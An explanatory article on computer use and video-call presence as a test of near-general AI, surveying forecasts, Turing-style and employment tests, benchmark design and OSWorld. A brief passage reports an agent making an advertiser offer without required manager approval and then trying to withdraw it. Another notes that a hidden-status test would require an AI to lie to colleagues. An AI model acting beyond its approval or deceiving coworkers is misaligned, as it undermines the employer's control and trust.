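# Computer use and video-call presence as a test of near-general AI

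## Why remote work is proposed as a threshold for general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ over whether physical work counts and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Some forecasters and AI companies therefore use a more practical test, which is whether a system could do the job of a remote worker. This means operating ordinary software through a screen, mouse and keyboard ("computer use") and taking part in live calls. A system that could do this for most jobs would have near-general capability, meaning competence across most work done through a computer, excluding physical labour.

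An accounts clerk who works from home might get an email from a supplier disputing an invoice. The clerk opens the payments spreadsheet, sees that the amounts don't match, and looks up the original order in the company's purchasing portal, an old program that nobody outside the firm has ever used. The portal has two versions of the order. Later, on a team call, a manager shares her screen, asks why the month's total has changed, and interrupts the answer with another question. The clerk then corrects the spreadsheet and replies to the supplier. The work is intellectually ordinary, but it involves four programs that have almost nothing in common except that a person can see and hear their output and respond with a mouse, keyboard and microphone.

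### The argument from a common interface

The case for treating a day like that as a threshold goes roughly as follows.

1. Most office work passes through one general interface. Software makers build programs for people, so nearly every program has a graphical interface, the windows, buttons and menus a person sees. Colleagues are on the other end of the same machine, by message or by call.
2. A system that masters this interface needs no custom connection to each program. Otherwise an engineer has to link the AI to the purchasing portal by typed commands or a direct connection between programs, and then start again for the next piece of software.
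3. An employer can therefore give the system almost any job that a person could do from home, including jobs its developers never thought of.

The first two steps don't establish the conclusion on their own. A system might click every button in the purchasing portal correctly and still be unable to identify the right version of the order. The argument therefore relies on an unstated premise that the interface is the bottleneck, and that the judgement behind the work is already in the model or comes with control of the computer. People dispute this premise for good reasons, but it was fairly plausible in 2024.

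### Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker

The best-known version of the argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. By that September, according to his biography in a Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar notice, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a financial stake in the forecast.

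Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to a new hire who arrived five minutes ago. The hire is smart enough to do a good part of many people's jobs but hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. Aschenbrenner called the model "hobbled" and thought developers had three things to fix. Models needed the background that a new employee picks up in the first month. They also needed to be able to work on one problem for a long time. He estimated that they could use only hundreds of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) for coherent reasoning, the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought, while a week's work would take hundreds of thousands. Finally, they needed to be able to use a computer.

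He considered computer use the most straightforward of these. Developers had been teaching models to handle individual tools, and he expected that they would soon "simply enable models to use a computer like a human would". Such a model would join Zoom calls, look things up online, message and email people, read shared documents, and work in the company's own applications. With all three repairs made, he expected the result to look a lot like a "drop-in remote worker". This would be an agent, a model that works towards a goal in repeated steps and sees the result of each one. It would join a company as a new employee does, talk to colleagues on the messaging service Slack, and take on projects that would take a person weeks.

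The term "drop-in" implies an economic prediction. Until such a worker exists, a company that wants to use AI has to change its procedures and connect the AI to its software, which is slow and tedious. A drop-in worker would need far less of this. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that many firms would still be adapting to weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrived, and that the economic gains would therefore come fairly suddenly.

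Aschenbrenner's description requires more than the ability to use a computer interface. An agent that fills in web forms perfectly but forgets the company's rules overnight, or goes off track after an hour, does not meet it. The short version of the argument, that an agent able to use a computer can more or less do the job, leaves out these other requirements.

He did hold the hidden premise, though, writing that the raw intelligence was mostly there, and part of his evidence came from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Comparing systems with people also requires a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. On MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, the best models went from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in mid-2022 and past 90 per cent by the time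 he wrote. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90. Human scores also vary widely on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists scored about 80 per cent in their own field, while PhDs from other sciences barely beat guessing after more than half an hour with Google. Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, got about 60 per cent, so whether it is above or below "human level" depends on which people are used as the baseline.

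His other evidence was that models score higher with further training and better tools and software around them. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the base version of GPT-4 scored 5 per cent, and the version OpenAI released after further training scored 20 per cent. Still better training, more tools and better surrounding software raised the score to nearly 40 per cent. On SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent by itself and between 14 and 23 per cent inside Devin, an early agent product.

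These gains are large, and they show that a model's score on its own can badly understate what it can do. They are weaker evidence that the interface was the bottleneck. Part of METR's improvement came from extra training, which changes the model itself and may well have improved its judgement. The exam results are limited evidence for a different reason. An exam question includes nearly everything the candidate needs, whereas the clerk's trouble with the two orders was that nobody had said which documents mattered.

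The premise has nonetheless persisted. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, a blog post about an Anthropic product called Claude Tag, Miessler says he is 85 per cent sure that AGI has arrived, by what he considers its best definition. By that definition, AGI is something a company can install and then treat as a knowledge worker. He writes that he had been waiting for a better model and now thinks the missing piece may have been an integration.

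### Amodei's definition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a definition that overlaps with Aschenbrenner's but requires much more. He dislikes the term AGI and wrote instead of "powerful AI". Such a system has the same interfaces as a person who works remotely. It can read and write, listen and speak, handle video, operate a mouse and keyboard, and go online. It can do anything those interfaces permit, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people. It can work independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer.

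The description so far fits a remote worker, but Amodei also sets requirements that no human, including the accounts clerk, would meet. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and use its interfaces more skillfully than the most capable humans. Developers would be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

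This definition is useful here because it lists intelligence and interfaces as separate items, and Amodei never infers one from the other. A system could in principle have every interface on the list and fail on intelligence, or prove theorems but be unable to use a purchasing portal. Anyone who adopts his wording has to check both, which people who rely on the argument from a common interface are tempted to skip. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition with the same list of interfaces.

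### Forerunners: from seeming human to doing the work

The idea of testing a machine's mind separately from its body goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game". An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the simpler form that most people now call the Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and has to identify the machine. The answers are typewritten so that voices don't reveal who is answering. Turing liked that this separated physical from intellectual capacities fairly sharply, and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty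 competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

The remote-work threshold draws nearly the same line as Turing's game, with a laptop instead of a teleprinter, but the candidate's task is different. Turing's witnesses could brag about their abilities as much as they pleased, because the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". The game also rewards some behaviour that no employer would want. In one sample exchange, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets an answer that is off by a hundred. The mistake helps the witness seem human, because Turing thought slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine.

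Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of typed conversation, which is shorter than most job interviews. Cohen (2005) remarked in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that critics who thought the test was on the wrong track tended, paradoxically, to ask for a more encompassing one.

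The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad was among those who wanted a broader test than Turing's. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he called Turing's version a "pen-pal" test because it covers only what people can do in writing, while people also recognise, handle and describe real objects. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that can do everything a real person can do in the world of objects and people, so that people can't tell its behaviour from a real person's. The robot's appearance doesn't count. He compared any narrower test to a physics whose laws of motion hold for only some objects in some situations, because one could invent endless theories to fit, most of them wrong.

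Harnad's second reason was what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary alone only gets from one unknown word to another, unless some of the words connect to experience. He therefore doubted that a machine without a robot's capacities could pass even the written test. Language models, which learn mostly from text and have no bodies, have since become fluent enough to cast doubt on his claim, though his test could last a lifetime and a short chat is no substitute for it. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad later ranked the tests, labelling the written, or pen-pal, test T2 and the robotic test T3. The remote worker falls between the two because it has to see a screen, hear speech and operate software, but doesn't have to handle physical objects.

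A public contest attempted something in this middle ground. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, launched an annual prize for the most human-like program in 1990. The first winner fooled half the judges, but only on a topic its maker had chosen, "whimsical conversation", and critics called the exercise shallow. Loebner responded by adding an audio-visual condition to the top prize. Powers's *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* lists the prizes as they stood in 1998: $100,000 and a gold medal for passing a version of the Total Turing Test, $25,000 and a silver medal for passing the plain Turing test, and $2,000 and a bronze medal for the year's best entry. Nobody had yet defined the audio-visual condition. The International Herald Tribune (2001) understood it to mean that a winner would have to look and sound like a person as well as appear to think like one.

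Powers proposed something closer to a classroom "show and tell". The judges would hand the candidate an object and discuss with it what the object was and what it was for. They would make allowances for candidates that could not see or hear, since some people can't either. He wanted to test whether the candidate could take in its surroundings and discuss them sensibly, and he thought sharp eyesight was irrelevant. A manager who shares her screen and asks about a number on it is doing much the same. The Loebner Prize contest ran for the last time in 2019 without awarding its gold or silver medal, but forecasters kept using the silver as a marker. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 41 people answered a companion question to *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) about the gap between a silver-level pass and AGI. They put it at 1.3 years.

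All of these tests depend on resemblance to a person. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed testing machines on jobs instead. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length. To pass Nilsson's "employment test", AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. He expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs. His lecture slides list the employment test directly beneath the Turing test, under the question of how anyone would know whether a computer was intelligent.

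In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote Nilsson arguing for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each occupation. They adopted this as a pragmatic goal because a fine-grained measure of general intelligence seemed out of reach. They contrasted it with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Moving Watson's technology to insurance or call-centre work would have taken substantial reprogramming, which they likened to performing brain surgery on an employee before every new kind of task. The drop-in remote worker, like the systems Nilsson wanted, is supposed to change jobs without an engineer's help.

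The employment test is much wider than remote work. Nilsson's sample list has 22 occupations, including roofer's helper, dishwasher, farm worker and home health aide. On a generous count, about eight could now be done from home, including paralegal, proofreader, computer programmer and, by video, marriage counsellor. Other proposals of the period also required a body. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lists a test in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house and another in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree. It ranks Nilsson's test as more demanding than either. The remote-work threshold keeps Nilsson's question about jobs but, like Turing's test, leaves out physical abilities. It also replaces what Nilsson meant as a sliding scale with a line that a system either has or hasn't crossed. This is convenient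 for forecasters, but it is hard to say where the line is.

Once chatbots could hold a conversation, interest shifted toward testing AI on work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought that AI had arguably already passed the Turing test and that this revealed little about what AI could achieve. His article *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* proposes the test in its title instead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks found it unclear what an AGI must be able to do, so he picked two specific jobs for it. According to *Beyond the Turing Test*, the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job" rather than whether it can think. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has since proposed a test along these lines, the Turing-AGI Test.

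Like older tests, the video call requires the candidate to have a voice and perhaps a face, but for a different purpose. Loebner's gold medal required a program to look and sound like a person so that judges would take it for one. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei requires the AI to fool its colleagues. The clerk's manager could know she was talking to an AI, as long as it could see the spreadsheet on her screen, handle her interruption and tell her why the total had changed.

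## Setting the conditions of the test

Someone who says that an AI can work like a remote employee might mean that it processed invoices for an afternoon at a simulated company, or that a real employer kept it on after three months. A system could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so a tester has to set the conditions beforehand. Andrew Ng and Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, have each described a test of this kind, with different conditions.

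### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Ng (2026) set out his test in a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs a job lasting several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. The job might be to train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng based these conditions on those of a remote worker who has a fully working computer but no webcam.

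Ng keeps the job secret because developers who know a test set end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. He also argues that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence, whereas Turing's interrogator could ask anything. He drops the deception from Turing's test. Programs competing for the Loebner Prize had to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges, and Ng suspects that this helped them more than intelligence did. Developers today mostly want systems that do economically useful work, so he would measure that work instead.

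Ng also wants to temper expectations of AGI. He thinks businesses promise it within a few quarters by setting a much lower bar, and that students and chief executives then plan around something that isn't coming so soon. He would welcome a competition that every AI failed. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had been achieved, on a definition that amounted to building a company worth a billion dollars (Fortune, 2026). In September, he and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, without specifying a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

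Nobody seems to have run Ng's test. The closest design is Trainee-Bench, published in the same month in *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026). An agent joins a simulated company as an intern. The software generates its tasks from 181 templates, withholds clues that the agent must find in files or get from colleagues, and gives written feedback at checkpoints. The best model tested, GLM-5, completed 45 per cent of the tasks, and agents were especially weak at seeking out missing information and learning from earlier tasks. Those models are now about a year old. Trainee-Bench also measures agents against preset checkpoints, whereas Ng wants a skilled human as the standard.

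A writer in a forum thread about *The Batch*, the newsletter that carries Ng's letters, objected that a judge can only grade a job built from familiar parts, and that language models have been trained on those parts. A system might then pass by recombining patterns from its training, without learning anything during the test. The writer conceded that such a system would still be very valuable. A human recruit who has used three other call-centre programs also recombines what he knows, and employers value that experience.

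A larger gap in the pass rule is that Ng doesn't say how many jobs or judges a system must face. Matching a skilled call-centre operator for a week doesn't show that an AI could do other jobs. Because the judge may choose any job, a pass ought to mean that the AI could do whichever job a judge might have chosen. Checking that would mean testing it on a sample of jobs, with a rule for choosing the sample.

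### Mann's economic Turing test

On a podcast in July 2025, Mann described a test based on a hiring decision and said he didn't invent the idea (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025). An employer contracts an agent for a month, or three months, to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed the test for that role.

Mann extends this to the whole economy with a basket of jobs, by analogy with the basket of goods statisticians use to measure inflation. If an agent could pass for the worker in about half of the jobs, weighted by money, he would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He says the exact thresholds don't matter much, but the weighting does. In a basket of 100 clerks earning $40,000 a year and 30 lawyers earning $200,000, a system that could do only the lawyers' work would account for 60 per cent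 of the pay and 23 per cent of the people.

The basket of jobs also needs a fixed date, because employers stop advertising a job once a cheap chatbot can do it. A basket drawn from this year's vacancies would leave out much of what AI can already do, and the threshold would rise as systems improved.

The main attraction of Mann's version is that an employer with money at stake will notice things that no examiner would think to check. But hiring decisions also depend on price, likeability and how badly the firm needs someone, so a desperate firm may keep a mediocre worker. Mann's version also brings back the deception that Ng removed, because the employer learns only afterwards that the worker is a machine.

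Neither man covers everything that a tester has to decide.

| Condition | Ng | Mann |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A whole computer; no ban on typed commands | Open |
| Human standard | A skilled professional | Someone the employer would hire |
| Tasks | The judge's choice, secret until the test | The job itself |
| Length | Several days | One to three months |
| Camera | Off | Open |
| AI status | Open | Hidden until the hiring decision |
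| Set-up help | Training and feedback | Open |
| Limits on cost and time | Open | Open |
| Reliability | Open | Up to the employer |

### What the candidate may use

The case for allowing only the graphical interface is that an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of company workflows depend on it, according to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). However, many office workers write scripts when doing so saves time, and this is widely accepted.

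The choice between screen and command access can move scores in either direction. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Some agents could use only the screen, and others only a library of commands for each application. The best screen agent completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2 per cent. However, the library lacked many of the commands the tasks needed, and the best command score rose to 69.3 per cent once the researchers added them. They used the answer checker to find the missing commands, so the higher score is an upper bound. Commands are usually faster. In a similar comparison, *OpenComputer* (2026), a command-line agent averaged 141 seconds a task while two screen agents averaged 288 and 622, although the screen agents passed more tasks.

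Recently, the difference in success between working through a screen and working through direct commands has been small, at least in some settings. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, had the same model do navigation and image-marking tasks both ways, and the scores were within four points. Some developers now combine the two methods. The agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) typed commands in 92 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work, so a high score for "computer use" may depend a lot on things other than clicking. For a test of remote work, a reasonable rule is to allow anything an employee could do on a company laptop, including scripts, and to forbid connections that an engineer builds specially for the test.

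The test should have a separate rule for set-up help, because a "drop-in" worker is supposed to need little of it. Much of this help comes from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and step limits. In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested models on month-end bookkeeping at simulated companies, and a harness designed for accounting added only 1.2 points on average. The effect can be much larger. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Letting a model remember its own reasoning is not cheating, and any employer would want the version that does. A tester can fairly require developers to finish the harness before they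 learn what the job is, and to report the hours they spent on it.

Performance also depends on how much a model is allowed to spend. When Kern and colleagues limited spending to $1 a task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 11.8 per cent of the grading criteria, and at $50 it met 55.2 per cent. The score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 barely changed, so which model scored higher depended on the budget. A tester who wants to know whether AI can do the work at all should set a loose limit. If the question is whether an employer would use it, the natural limit is what a person would be paid for the same work, and the deadlines should match a person's too.

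### Whom it has to match

The date when AI reaches "human level" can vary considerably depending on which people it is compared with. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of the same bookkeeping tasks. They averaged about 37 per cent, and the best scored about 90. OpenAI's o3 passed the average in spring 2025. Its successor GPT-5 reached about 69 per cent, still well below the best accountant, and Claude Opus 5 has since scored 100 per cent on all 20 attempts. A novice baseline suits claims about entry-level hiring, and Ng's "skilled human" is better for claims about doing the job well. With either baseline, matching people on these well-defined, medium-length tasks is a much smaller achievement than doing their jobs.

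A human baseline can also be low for reasons unrelated to skill. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through simulated workdays in 60 occupations, with other AI models playing their colleagues, and had professionals work through some of the same days. The professionals working alone met only 39.6 per cent of the requirements. Because they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time, *CoworkerBench* treats their scores as a floor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires testers to state how long people had and what resources they could use, and warns that poorly supported participants produce an artificially low baseline.

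Equipment matters for the same reason. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, both give their ideas to the same coding agent, which isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. Testers of remote work must also decide whether the people they compare with the AI may use AI themselves. In the workday study by Barres and colleagues, an AI assistant raised the share of requirements people met by 20.2 percentage points. A comparison with unaided people helps show whether the AI can replace a worker who doesn't use AI. Where most workers already have an AI assistant, a comparison with people who have one may be more relevant.

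### Which tasks, and for how long

Fixed tasks let other people repeat a test and compare systems from different years, while undisclosed tasks make rehearsal harder. Kern and colleagues got some of both benefits by fixing 160 tasks, keeping them hidden and publishing ten separate samples. A test with no fixed questions can also produce a ranking consistent with standard benchmarks. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) reports such a ranking from a test in which nine language models questioned one another, each trying to tell a copy of itself from an imitator.

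A judge who is free to choose the tasks can choose ones that AI fails. Barres and colleagues generated 3,354 candidate tasks and accepted 100, each of which at least one of four models had failed at least once. Selecting tasks this way is good for finding weaknesses, but an agent's pass rate on them is a poor estimate of how often it would get through an ordinary workday. To estimate that, the judge has to test the agent on the tasks that come up in the job, including the dull and easy ones.

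Testers can afford to run hundreds of short tasks, but these can't show whether a worker still follows a rule on Thursday that it heard on Monday. Long tests can, but they are usually too expensive to run more than a few times, and a single successful run may be luck. Speed also complicates long tests, since an AI may clear two weeks of backlog in an hour. In the simulated workdays, each turn the agent takes advances a simulated clock by 30 seconds, so deadlines are equally tight for fast and slow models. This lets testers compare judgement separately from speed, but a test with live human colleagues needs a real clock.

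### Camera and disclosure

An accounts clerk can take part in a call by voice alone. If the camera must be on, a system also needs an acceptable face, and it might fail because of its avatar even though its work was fine. Clients in teaching or sales may expect to see someone, so tests of those jobs should include video. A tester who leaves video out should claim a result only for work with the camera off.

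Hiding the AI's status guards against prejudice, because people may grade a spreadsheet higher or lower if they know a machine made it. But it also requires deception, as Turing's game does, since an AI that has to pass for human must lie when a colleague asks about its weekend. Telling the colleagues but not the graders would keep most of the benefit of secrecy without the deception.

### Average success or reliability

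The same runs can look strong or weak depending on how the tester counts them. In the simulated workdays of Barres and colleagues, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2 per cent of tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it passed 84.0 per cent of tasks at least once and 50.0 per cent every time.

If every task had been equally hard for the agent, with a 68.2 per cent chance of success on each run, those two figures would have been about 97 and 32 per cent. The agent's failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks. It reliably completes about half the tasks, never completes about a sixth, and is inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks fell into each group could make good use of the agent, but they couldn't identify those groups from a single average.

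Averaging over several runs also can't make up for some errors. In one task the agent, working as a television programming director, had to wait for the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. In two of three runs it made the offer without waiting, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

Bookkeeping is a starker example. In July the leading model in Kern and colleagues' tests met 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria on average, but no model got more than 2.6 per cent of tasks entirely right in all eight runs. Mercor's leaderboard, *APEX Benchmarks*, has since added newer models. Requiring eight perfect runs is harsh, and a tester who does so should find out how many accountants could meet that standard.

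### An illustration: two weeks as an accounts assistant

The protocol below is one example of a full set of conditions. Nobody has run it, and a tester could reasonably choose other numbers.

1. The candidate works for ten days as an accounts assistant at one of five fictional wholesalers. It has a company laptop with email, chat, a spreadsheet, an accounting package and Zoom, but no webcam. It also has to use a purchasing portal that the organisers wrote for the test and that accepts no typed commands. Scripts are fine everywhere else.
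2. The first two days are training. Every candidate gets the same handbook and two one-hour calls with a manager, who goes on answering questions for the rest of the fortnight. The AI's developers hand over a finished system before they learn the occupation, and report how long they spent preparing it.
3. Forty graded tasks arrive over the other eight days. Two practising accountants draw them from the records of real accounts departments, without trying them on any AI. The candidate matches invoices, reconciles the bank account and explains a changed total to a manager who shares her screen and interrupts. Six tasks include something the candidate must not do, such as paying into a supplier's new bank account on the strength of an email.
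4. Actors play the manager and the suppliers, and they know which candidates are AI. Two other accountants, who don't know, grade the written work and the call transcripts against a list of requirements. A task counts only if it meets all of them. A third accountant settles disagreements.
5. The comparison group is 15 accounts assistants with two to five years' experience, three at each company. They receive normal pay and a bonus for good results, and they work in real time without AI. The AI also works 15 fortnights, three at each company, and keeps no memory from one to the next.
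6. The AI passes if it meets four conditions. Its median score is at most two tasks below the human median. No more than three of its fortnights fall below the fourth-lowest human score. It commits no more of the forbidden acts in total than the human group. Running it for a fortnight costs no more than an assistant's pay.

The test allows a margin of two tasks because a system exactly as good as the median person would otherwise fail about half the time by chance. Three fortnights may fall below the fourth-lowest human score because, barring ties, three of the human scores do. The test counts forbidden acts separately because agents can be good at paperwork but poor at restraint. In the study by Barres and colleagues, agents met 92.8 per cent of technical requirements but only 61.3 per cent of the organisational ones that called for discretion and fairness. The graders have a written list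 because, when the researchers asked five AI models to judge workdays without one, four of them missed more than half of the failures. The test would take 300 supervised working days, which may be one reason nobody has run one of this kind.

The test is void, whatever the score, if a person secretly helps the AI, even by correcting one entry overnight. The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026) recounts how the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton, toured Europe and America for about 85 years with a chess player hidden inside it. The organisers should therefore run the AI on machines they control and log every keystroke and outside connection. The test is also void if the developers saw the tasks or altered the system after handing it over, or if the graders found out whose work they were marking.

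Smaller accidents void a single fortnight, which the candidate then repeats with fresh tasks. A supplier's email might fail to go out, or an actor might give away an answer. Barres and colleagues discard any run in which the scripted events didn't happen as written. The organisers have to decide which fortnights to discard before they see the scores, apply the same rules to the human group and publish every fortnight they discard. Otherwise they could keep discarding failures until the system passed.

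## Testing control of a computer on short tasks

Nobody has tested an AI over a fortnight like that one, but developers have tested many agents on short desktop tasks. A typical task, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet, takes a person a couple of minutes. On the standard test, OSWorld, the best agents now complete almost nine in ten tasks. The students who set its human baseline completed about seven in ten, but the comparison has several problems.

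### From a screenshot to a click

An agent operates a computer in a loop. The harness takes a screenshot, the model picks an action, and the harness carries it out.

One OSWorld task starts with a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc, a free program much like Excel. The agent has to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the value from the cell above. For example, the sheet might give each region's name only on the first row of its group. If B4 contains "North" and the next three cells down are empty, the agent has to enter "North" in all three.

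1. The harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model along with the instruction.
2. The model reads the image. It has to recognise the spreadsheet, find columns B to E and notice which cells are blank.
3. The model chooses an action. In Calc, selecting B4 to B7 and pressing Ctrl and D copies the top cell into the three below it.
4. The model turns this choice into positions on the screen. A mouse can't go to "cell B4", only to a point such as 212 pixels from the left edge and 318 from the top, so the model writes out numbers for the start and end of the drag.
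5. The harness moves the mouse and presses the keys.
6. The harness captures the screen again, and the model checks that the three cells now contain "North". If the drag began one row too high, they contain something else, and the model has to notice this and undo it.

The agent repeats the loop for each gap, then saves the file, responds to any dialog box Calc opens about the file format, and declares the task finished.

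Researchers call the fourth step "grounding", and early agents were especially bad at it. To click a Save button, a model has to give the button's position as two coordinates, and the button may be only 25 pixels wide on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. Developers often shrink the screenshot to save computation, which makes small targets harder to hit. If the screenshot is shrunk to half the screen's width, an error of eight pixels in it becomes 16 on the screen, enough to miss the button. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the company's earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7 per cent on the repaired version of OSWorld, and 74.0 per cent when it received the screenshots at their original resolution.

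Developers can also make grounding easier. Many programs supply an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, boxes and cells on the screen, which screen readers for blind people use. A model given this list can look up the position of the Save button. Alternatively, the harness can draw a numbered box around each item, and the model answers with a number. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried these methods in *OSWorld* and found that the best one depended on the model. Numbered boxes are little help in a spreadsheet, which has hundreds of cells to label. Some programs supply no usable list, and the accounts clerk's old purchasing portal could easily be one of them. Plain screenshots work with any program that a person can see. They gave the lowest scores at the time, but Xie and colleagues expected agents to rely on them eventually.

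In OSWorld, the model writes each action as a short piece of Python code, so an action can be a single click or a loop that fills ten gaps. Batching actions saves time and helps an agent stay within its step limit, but the agent doesn't see the screen until the batch ends. If Calc opens a warning box after the second gap, the remaining keystrokes go into the box. The agent can also skip the mouse and write a script that edits the spreadsheet file directly.

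The model has access to earlier screens only if the harness sends them again. Xie and colleagues supplied the last three screens and actions, so an agent that had scrolled down to row 30 might have no record of what it did at the top. A longer history helped when it included text descriptions of the screen, but not when it consisted of screenshots alone. Newer models have room for many more earlier steps; GPT-5.4, for example, accepts up to a million tokens.

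### Training by demonstration and by trial

Language models learn mainly from text, and people rarely write down where they moved the mouse. Xie and colleagues thought this explained why models in 2024 failed at simple formatting tasks, such as removing the highlighting from a document, but did well on some difficult programming tasks.

One remedy is to record people using software, pair each screen with the action the person took next, and train the model to predict that action. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, looks at UI-TARS and OpenCUA, then the most successful models with published technical details. It attributes their success mainly to large collections of such recordings. But competent people make few mistakes, so the recordings may give a model little practice at recovering from its own.

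Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The agent attempts a task, an automatic checker scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. For the spreadsheet task, the checker can be a short script that compares the saved file with a correct copy. The script is much easier to write than demonstrations of every good way to fill the cells, and it can score any number of attempts.

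AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) describes how the company trained a system called OSAgent. The company ran the agent on simulated computers, scored its attempts with checkers, updated the model and repeated the cycle, using hundreds of thousands of tasks. It also trained the agent to check the result of each action and correct a failed step on its next turn.

Models gained some skill at using computers without being trained specifically for it. In XLANG Lab's tests on OSWorld tasks, OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, scored up to 23 per cent, while the older GPT-4o had scored about 5 per cent. This is some evidence that as general models improve, they will also get better at using computers.

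### From web pages to whole desktops

Researchers were training agents to click on web pages long before companies sold such agents. World of Bits, a 2017 research platform, had agents carry out small tasks on web pages with a mouse and keyboard. A later collection, MiniWoB++, had 125 web tasks. Xie and colleagues pointed out that such tests left out ordinary actions like right-clicking or holding down Ctrl to select several items.

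Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. OpenAI said the model behind Operator took in the screen as pixels and acted through the mouse and keyboard. The model completed 87 per cent of tasks on WebVoyager, a test that uses live websites such as Amazon, but only 58.1 per cent on the harder WebArena. Operator used a specialised model, but OpenAI first built computer use into its main general-purpose model with GPT-5.4, in March 2026.

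### OSWorld and its human baseline

Xie and colleagues designed OSWorld to test agents on a whole computer. Each of its 369 tasks runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to the same starting point. The machine runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with real programs such as Chrome, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing the tasks, mostly from forums, tutorials and how-to videos. About 27 per cent of the tasks involve more than one program.

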